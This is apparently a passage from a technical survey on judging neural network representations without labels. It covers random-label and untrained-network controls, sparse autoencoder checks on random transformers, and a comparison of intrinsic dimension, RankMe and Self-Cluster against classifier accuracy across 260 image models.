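Measuring clusters on new images helps, because collapse describes only the training images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones. Clusters are poor evidence of meaning if they appear only in the training images, or if they differ between training runs when measured on new images. Nguyen, Levie and Lienen (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, also cite evidence that collapse is less complete, leaving looser clusters, when a network memorises examples with bad labels.

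ID can rise in a network even as its points collapse. A fully collapsed cluster would be a single point, with a dimension of zero, but real networks only approach collapse, and the TwoNN estimate does not depend on a cluster's size. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 0.30 and 0.33, the ratio of the distances is 1.1, and it is still 1.1 after the cluster shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The estimate depends on how many directions the points scatter in. Images that share only a random label have little in common, so they may well scatter in more directions than images of the same digit do. This explanation is plausible, but the two results come from different networks and images, so ID need not rise in every collapsed layer.

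Effective rank could even rise when the labels are random. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the weights of inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. The rank of a layer's weights limits how many directions its output can vary in before the non-linear step, so RankMe might be higher in the network that only memorised. Checking this would require measuring the activations as well as the weights.

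### When random labels still teach something

A network trained on random labels can still learn something useful. Anagnostidis and colleagues trained image networks on random labels, with and without augmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as crops, mirror images and recoloured versions. They then classified each new image by the true categories of its 20 nearest neighbours in a late layer. The table gives the percentage accuracy for a ResNet18.

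| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |

With augmentation, the network came close to one trained on the true labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that the network lacks the capacity to memorise every altered copy separately, so it has to learn what the copies of an image have in common. Self-supervised networks learn useful features in a similar way. Only the last few layers memorised the random labels, and the layers before them organised images by content. A high score for those earlier layers would be correct, so this network is a poor null control.

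Without augmentation, training on random labels lowered the late layer's accuracy below its level before training. Near the input, accuracy fell much less, from 36.9% to 34.3%. The apparent benefit of learning therefore depends on the control. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on true labels scored 71 percentage points higher than the one that had memorised random labels, but 43 points higher than the untrained one. The 43-point gain is the better estimate of what training added, because memorising destroyed structure that the untrained network already had.

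### What untrained networks pass on

Guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the untrained network's accuracy. Images in the same category often have similar colours and layouts, and random weights can preserve much of this similarity and may even sharpen it. According to the 2022 review *Neural Collapse*, earlier work showed that in a shallow network with random weights, the angles between inputs of the same class shrink faster than the angles between inputs of different classes.

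Intrinsic dimension (ID) passes this control when judged by how it rises and falls across layers. Ansuini and colleagues found a nearly flat ID profile in an untrained VGG16, an image classifier. Training greatly raised the ID of the middle layers and lowered the ID of the last hidden layer. Schulte and Rügamer doubt that such estimates track the true ID, but training changed whatever they do track. The number of linear directions needed to cover 90% of the variance failed the control, because its profile looked much the same before and after training.

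A low ID by itself is less informative than the shape of the profile. The raw images had a low ID, and the random layers roughly preserved it, so the untrained network had a low ID throughout.

### Syntax in a random encoder

Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, ran this control on networks that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), with results taken modulo 10. Each expression has a syntax tree that shows which operations are nested inside which. They measured how similar each pair of expressions was by counting the fragments their trees share, then compared these similarities with those in the network's final state.

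They used two scores. The first was ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA), with a Pearson correlation. For the second, they described each expression by its similarity to 200 reference expressions, once according to the network and once according to the trees. They then used linear regression to predict the tree-based description from the network-based one, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. They also used ordinary linear regression to predict each tree's depth and each expression's value. The table compares an untrained network with one trained on the most relevant task.

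| Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tree depth, linear regression | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Value of the expression, linear regression | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Whole trees, RSA | −0.33 | 0.53 |
| Whole trees, RSA with regression | 0.63 | 0.96 |

The first two rows suggest that the untrained network scores high because deeply nested expressions are usually long and have many brackets. Even a random network ends in a different state after reading more symbols, so a regression can recover the depth from that state. An expression's value is almost unrelated to its length and brackets, so the network has to learn to compute it.

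For English, Chrupała and Alishahi used 2,002 sentences and removed the words from the trees, so that only grammar counted. RSA for the sentence encoder InferSent was 0.24 untrained and 0.30 trained. For the best layer of BERT, it was 0.14 untrained and 0.32 trained. Counting the words in each sentence, without any network, gave 0.18. When large shared fragments counted fully, the untrained networks scored zero or below, while trained InferSent scored 0.10 and trained BERT 0.18. A more demanding reference can therefore separate learned structure from information already present in the words.

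Chrupała and Alishahi recommend subtracting the untrained score for ordinary RSA, where training first has to overcome a negative correlation. In the arithmetic example, this gives a gain of 0.86. They warn against subtracting regression scores, because a regression may read the same information from the two networks in completely different ways. Subtraction can also understate an improvement. A rise from 0.63 to 0.96 is a gain of only 0.33, but if the squared correlation is the share of variance explained, the unexplained share falls from 60% to 8%.

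### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Scores for descriptions of sparse autoencoder features turn out to be surprisingly weak on this control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

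- the model's real starting weights, before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained word vectors at the input and output
- the trained model with a new random vector for every token it reads, so that the same word never has the same vector twice

In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the three versions with random weights overlapped with those for the trained model. Only the version with random input vectors scored near chance. Detection gave similar results, so the uneven marking that Chen found in fuzzing tests probably doesn't explain the overlap. Training gave a clearer advantage in the smallest models, and earlier work had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers and chess models.

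The results with random input vectors suggest the cause. In a random transformer, the word "papers" still enters as the same vector each time, and some of this pattern survives in later layers. An autoencoder can learn a feature for that pattern, and "the word 'papers'" is then an accurate description of the feature. One feature at layer 20 of a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which share that piece of text but no common meaning.

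Heap and colleagues partly separated the trained model from the random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy of this spread is 0 bits for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. It rose with depth in the trained model and was generally lower in the random ones. But the version with random input vectors also had high entropy, so entropy alone can't identify the trained model. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can miss the difference, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

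In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. Their mildest restriction kept each feature's direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. Autoencoders restricted this way scored close to ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a single feature that identifies a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in the model's output without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

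The restriction leaves plenty of room to learn, so these results are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Under a stricter control that fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, but in one comparison the score for identifying concepts was 0.70 with or without the restriction. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict against autoencoders.

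### What a failed control shows

If a control scores as high as the trained network, the score can't distinguish the two. The trained network may still encode meaning, because the control may contain real structure from its inputs. The gain over the control is usually the useful measure, but the content can differ even when the gain is zero, as Heap and colleagues' features show.

Each control also tests only for what it removes:

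| Control | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels, no augmentation | Any link between inputs and labels | Training, and the pressure to separate labels |
| Random labels, with augmentation | The same link | Learning from altered copies |
| Untrained network | Everything learned | Architecture and the structure of the inputs |
| New random vector for every token | The identity of words | The trained weights |
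| Autoencoder with fixed random parts | Part of what the autoencoder learns | The trained language model |
| Shuffled text | Word order and coherence | The trained weights and word frequencies |
| Shuffled pairs | The match between two descriptions | The arrangement within each representation |

A score can pass one control and fail another. An untrained network would not have tight clusters around the training labels, so a researcher who used only an untrained network as a control might mistake these clusters for learned meaning. The random-label control shows that training can produce them even when the labels have no meaning.

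A self-supervised network has no labels to shuffle, and retraining a large one on meaningless data could take as much compute as the original training. Testing an untrained copy takes much less, but the choice of random weights matters. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the real starting weights did, so they are a stricter control.

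## Does predicting task accuracy show that a layer is meaningful?

Researchers usually defend a label-free score by showing that it improves when a representation is good, rather than with null controls, which test whether it falls when there is no meaning to find. Most judge a representation by how accurately a simple classifier can use it to sort inputs into categories. This was the main evidence for RankMe and IdEst, and newer scores rely on it too. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) introduces Persistence, which links points within a set distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and adds up how long separate groups and holes in the cloud of points last. In tests on financial data, user behaviour and recommendations, Persistence was consistently among the two label-free scores that correlated best with task performance.

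Other researchers rely on such correlations. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies models for microscope images of tissue, uses RankMe to measure how a model's representations vary with magnification, and justifies this by citing RankMe's reported correlation with task performance. But even if models with higher RankMe tend to perform better, a single model may not work best at the magnification where its RankMe is highest.

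### The comparison of 260 models

In August 2026, Arputharaj and colleagues published a test of seven label-free scores on 260 image models. Of these, 209 were trained with labels, 32 were self-supervised, and 19 combined both kinds of training. They computed each score on the last layer before any classifier, using the class token for Vision Transformers and an average over image positions for convolutional networks.

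The six main datasets were CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), ImageNet, Food-101, Flowers-102, Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land use). On each, the researchers measured accuracy with two classifiers. One was a linear classifier with weights

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,

where each row of *X* is a training image's representation scaled to length 1, *Y* has a 1 for the right category and 0 elsewhere, and λ = 0.001. This least-squares formula gives the weights in one step, without the long training of an ordinary probe. The other classifier gave each test image the category of its nearest neighbour among the training images.

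Many of the 260 models are closely related, such as about two dozen versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained. Treating them as independent would make the results look too certain. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore grouped models with the same base architecture, width and training objective, drew whole groups at random 1,000 times, and recalculated the correlations each time. They also corrected for the large number of correlations they tested.

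The table gives Spearman correlations with accuracy for the least-squares classifier, then for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Values in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension (ID) | RankMe | Self-Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60, −0.55 | 0.24, 0.34 | (−0.18), −0.53 |
| ImageNet | −0.63, −0.67 | 0.22, 0.37 | (−0.09), −0.44 |
| Food-101 | −0.37, −0.37 | 0.38, 0.47 | −0.30, −0.58 |
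| Flowers-102 | −0.76, −0.69 | (0.09), 0.31 | −0.26, −0.55 |
| Places-365 | −0.18, −0.21 | 0.46, 0.54 | −0.27, −0.60 |
| EuroSAT | −0.21, −0.25 | 0.42, 0.56 | (0.09), −0.36 |

ID was the only score that correlated significantly with accuracy on all six datasets with both classifiers, and Arputharaj and colleagues call it the most reliable of the seven. Lower ID went with higher accuracy, as Mordacq and colleagues had found with a different estimator. But the correlation was weak for scenes and satellite images, where RankMe predicted accuracy clearly better.

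### Correlations that reverse within groups

Drawing whole groups of models corrects for their similarity, but it can't remove the influence of a third factor that affects both the score and the accuracy. Suppose a researcher compares three narrow networks with three wide ones:

| Network | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow A | 100 | 64% |
| Narrow B | 110 | 62% |
| Narrow C | 120 | 60% |
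| Wide A | 300 | 84% |
| Wide B | 310 | 82% |
| Wide C | 320 | 80% |

The Spearman correlation between rank and accuracy is 0.54 across all six networks, but −1 among networks of the same width. The pooled correlation is positive only because the wide networks have both higher ranks and higher accuracy. Pooling can also make a good score look bad. If the accuracies, in order of increasing rank, were 80, 82 and 84 for the narrow networks and 60, 62 and 64 for the wide ones, the correlation would be −0.54 overall but 1 within each width.

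Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs with real networks. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed about 150 image classifiers from a contest to predict networks' accuracy on new data. One of their scores was the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues of a network's weights. In a set of 54 networks, the exponent fell as accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, but rose with accuracy across all depths combined. This reversal did not occur in the contest's other set, of 96 networks.

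### Architecture, width and size

Arputharaj and colleagues repeated their analysis within four types of architecture (ConvNeXT, RegNet, ResNet and Vision Transformer) and, separately, within four ranges of layer width. With six datasets, each grouping gives 24 correlations. The table shows how many were significant for the least-squares classifier. The correlations should be positive for RankMe and negative for ID and Self-Cluster.

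| Score | Within architectures | Within width ranges |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 23 as expected, 0 opposite | 3 as expected, 2 opposite |
| ID | 16 as expected, 0 opposite | 16 as expected, 1 opposite |
| Self-Cluster | 10 as expected, 1 opposite | 5 as expected, 1 opposite |

RankMe's correlation with accuracy on Places-365 was 0.46 across all models but 0.94 among RegNets. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture had obscured the correlation, and they advise against using these scores to rank models with different architectures.

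The results by width suggest that simply choosing the widest network could probably have achieved much of what RankMe did within an architecture. Larger versions of an architecture tend to be both wider and more accurate, and RankMe tends to grow with width. The RegNets, for example, range in width from 368 to 4,920 coordinates. When the researchers divided RankMe by width, only one of the 24 correlations within architectures was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Dividing by width can overcorrect, but the results within width ranges support the same conclusion.

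Mordacq and colleagues give an example of the same problem. The largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion parameters, has a very different RankMe from a smaller DINOv3 model, although the two have similar accuracy on ImageNet.

ID predicts accuracy more reliably, but not on every dataset. Among the 64 ResNets, it had no significant correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100, Food-101, Places-365 or EuroSAT, and on two of these datasets the estimated correlation was positive. On ImageNet, the correlation was −0.45. Ansuini and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation of 0.99 between ID and error in five ResNets, although they used a different kind of correlation.

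To check whether ID merely reflects model size, Arputharaj and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each ranking that the number of parameters can predict. The correlation with accuracy was then −0.67 for ImageNet and −0.66 for Flowers-102, so size does not explain those results. The correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 for CIFAR-100 and from −0.37 to −0.21 for Food-101, and it nearly disappeared for Places-365 (−0.02).

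### Training objective

Self-Cluster is low when representations spread evenly over a sphere. With a least-squares classifier, its correlation with accuracy among the 32 self-supervised models was between −0.63 and −0.91 on five datasets. On the sixth, EuroSAT, it was −0.25 and not significant. Among the models trained with labels, none of the six correlations was significant. When all the models are taken together, Self-Cluster looks almost useless for predicting accuracy.

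Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. Many self-supervised methods push representations apart to prevent collapse, so an uneven spread can mean that the method has failed to do so. Training with labels isn't designed to spread representations out. Some supervised Vision Transformers have a Self-Cluster score near 1, which means almost all their representations point in nearly the same direction, yet a linear classifier can still use the small differences between them.

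Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for self-supervised models, but among these models it correlated significantly with task accuracy only on Places-365 and EuroSAT. NE-Sum, which gives more weight to the largest direction, had significant correlations on all six datasets. This fits the finding by Kuznetsov and colleagues that most failures of self-supervised models come from linear deficiencies, but it also shows that related scores can give very different results. The comparison included only 32 models, many from the DINO family, so these differences need confirmation.

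### The choice of classifier

The difference between supervised and self-supervised models depends on the classifier. With nearest neighbours, Self-Cluster's correlations among supervised models were significant on all six datasets, ranging from −0.40 to −0.52. For Vision Transformers, switching to nearest neighbours changed the correlations from insignificant on every dataset to between −0.84 and −0.94.

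Arputharaj and colleagues exclude these results when they compare groups, because Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour classifier both depend on similarities between pairs of images. They are right that a shared method can inflate a correlation. But nearest neighbours matter at least as much as flat boundaries for judging whether a layer places similar inputs near each other, so Self-Cluster may be more useful for that purpose than the least-squares results suggest.

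The condition number is a clearer example of a measure whose correlation with accuracy can mislead. It is the largest singular value of the table of representations divided by the smallest non-zero one, and a high value means that small changes in the data can greatly change a least-squares solution. With the least-squares classifier, its correlation with accuracy was 0.33 on CIFAR-100, 0.37 on Places-365 and 0.55 on EuroSAT. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the correlation fell to 0.04 on both CIFAR-100 and Places-365, but was still 0.33 on EuroSAT.

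Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the apparent success to the way the least-squares classifier computes its weights. This doesn't explain why the correlation is positive, since an unstable solution should lower accuracy. Width may partly explain it, because the condition number also tends to grow with width, and only five of its 24 correlations within the four width ranges were significantly positive.

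Changing the classifier can even reverse a result. On DTD, an additional dataset of texture photographs, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was −0.40 with least squares and 0.53 with nearest neighbours. One possible reason is that DTD is small. A least-squares classifier with so little regularisation can do very badly when a layer has about as many coordinates as there are training images, and a high-rank layer is more likely to have that many.

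In their original study of RankMe, Garrido and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network or nearest neighbours. But all their models used the same main network, so the representations they classified all had the same width.

### Datasets seen in training

Most of the 260 models had ImageNet in their training data, usually with its labels. Low ID and high accuracy on ImageNet could therefore both reflect how well a network has fitted the training task, and the correlation might not hold for unfamiliar data. Arputharaj and colleagues advise caution with the ImageNet results for this reason.

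ID's strongest correlation was on Flowers-102, so familiar images can't fully explain its success. Still, flowers are objects in ordinary photographs, like much of ImageNet, and ID did worst on scenes and satellite images, which resemble ImageNet less. Among self-supervised models, higher ID even went with higher nearest-neighbour accuracy on EuroSAT (correlation 0.52). A researcher with a new kind of scientific image therefore has little reason to assume that the results for flowers will apply.

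### What category accuracy leaves out

Even without these problems, a correlation would support only the claim that a layer is useful for sorting inputs into particular categories. It would not show that the layer arranges inputs as people do or that the network uses the arrangement. Category accuracy can also depend on features that people would not consider essential to an object, such as the water around a ship. In an influential experiment, convolutional networks were given images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, and they mostly assigned the images to the category that matched the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion that such networks are biased towards texture. They point out that the texture had an advantage because it covered the background as well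 as the object, and that a network's output may follow one feature when two conflict without depending on that feature in ordinary images.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time. They smoothed images to reduce texture, or cut them into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid disrupts an object's overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up its parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after coarse shuffling, but only 28% after fine shuffling. People kept 76% after fine shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. Smoothing removed only about half of the measured texture, so the 20% loss may understate how much texture matters.

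On this evidence, the standard network recognises objects largely by small local shapes and depends on them far more than people do. This would not be evident from its accuracy on ordinary photographs. But what counts as a superficial feature depends on the data. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images rely more on texture, and a forest seen from above is arguably recognisable partly by its texture.

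### Final layers and inner layers

The most serious limitation for choosing a layer is that Arputharaj and colleagues compared the last layers of different models. A score that ranks 260 last layers perfectly could still rank the wrong layer first within each network.

The last layer is also often not the best one. According to *Layer by Layer*, it can become too specialised in the training task. If it is more specialised in some models than in others, comparing last layers partly measures this difference, and a model with excellent middle layers may look poor.

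A better test would compute the score and the accuracy at every layer of one network, then repeat this for many networks. The layers being compared would then share the same architecture, training data and objective, and in most transformers the same width. Depth could still confound the comparison, because any score that peaks in the middle layers will correlate with accuracy if accuracy peaks there too. The most useful result would be how much accuracy is lost by using the layer the score selects instead of the most accurate one.

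### Why accuracy may still be the best check

Defenders of accuracy can reply that a label-free score needs some outside check, and that human judgements and interventions on activations also have weaknesses. If one task is too narrow, testing on many different tasks helps. A classifier may recognise ships by the water around them, but water won't help it identify fungi or zebra behaviour, so a layer that does well on all these tasks is unlikely to depend on one shortcut.

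*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) shows how much the range of tasks matters. Stevens tested 46 image models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton under a microscope, animals in camera-trap photographs and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variance in average performance on these tasks. Among models with more than 75% ImageNet accuracy, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.42, with a wide confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.65.

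Stevens estimates that ImageNet puts two of these stronger models in the wrong order about 30% of the time. He applies the formula (1 − ρ)/2 to Spearman's rank correlation, but it is exact only for Kendall's, which is usually smaller, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. A label-free score that predicted ImageNet accuracy perfectly would put the same pairs in the wrong order.

The reply is partly convincing. Accuracy on many dissimilar tasks is better evidence than accuracy on ImageNet, and it is probably the best available check of whether a layer is useful. Arputharaj and colleagues' ten datasets are a step towards that variety, but all are for image classification, and most contain everyday objects.

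Averaging over many tasks can hide large differences between them, however. In Stevens's results, the video model V-JEPA scored 9.2 out of 100 on recognising individual belugas, while SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and text, scored 3.6. On identifying species in camera-trap photographs, V-JEPA scored 6.0 and SigLIP 2 scored 29.3. (Specialised systems do far better on both.)

A label-free score gives each layer a single value for a collection of images, so it can't show whether different tasks on those images favour different layers. One set of whale photographs could have labels for species, individual animals or behaviour, and a different layer might be best for each. At most, the score can predict which layers tend to do well across many uses. A researcher with one use in mind would still need at least a few labels to check the choice of layer.
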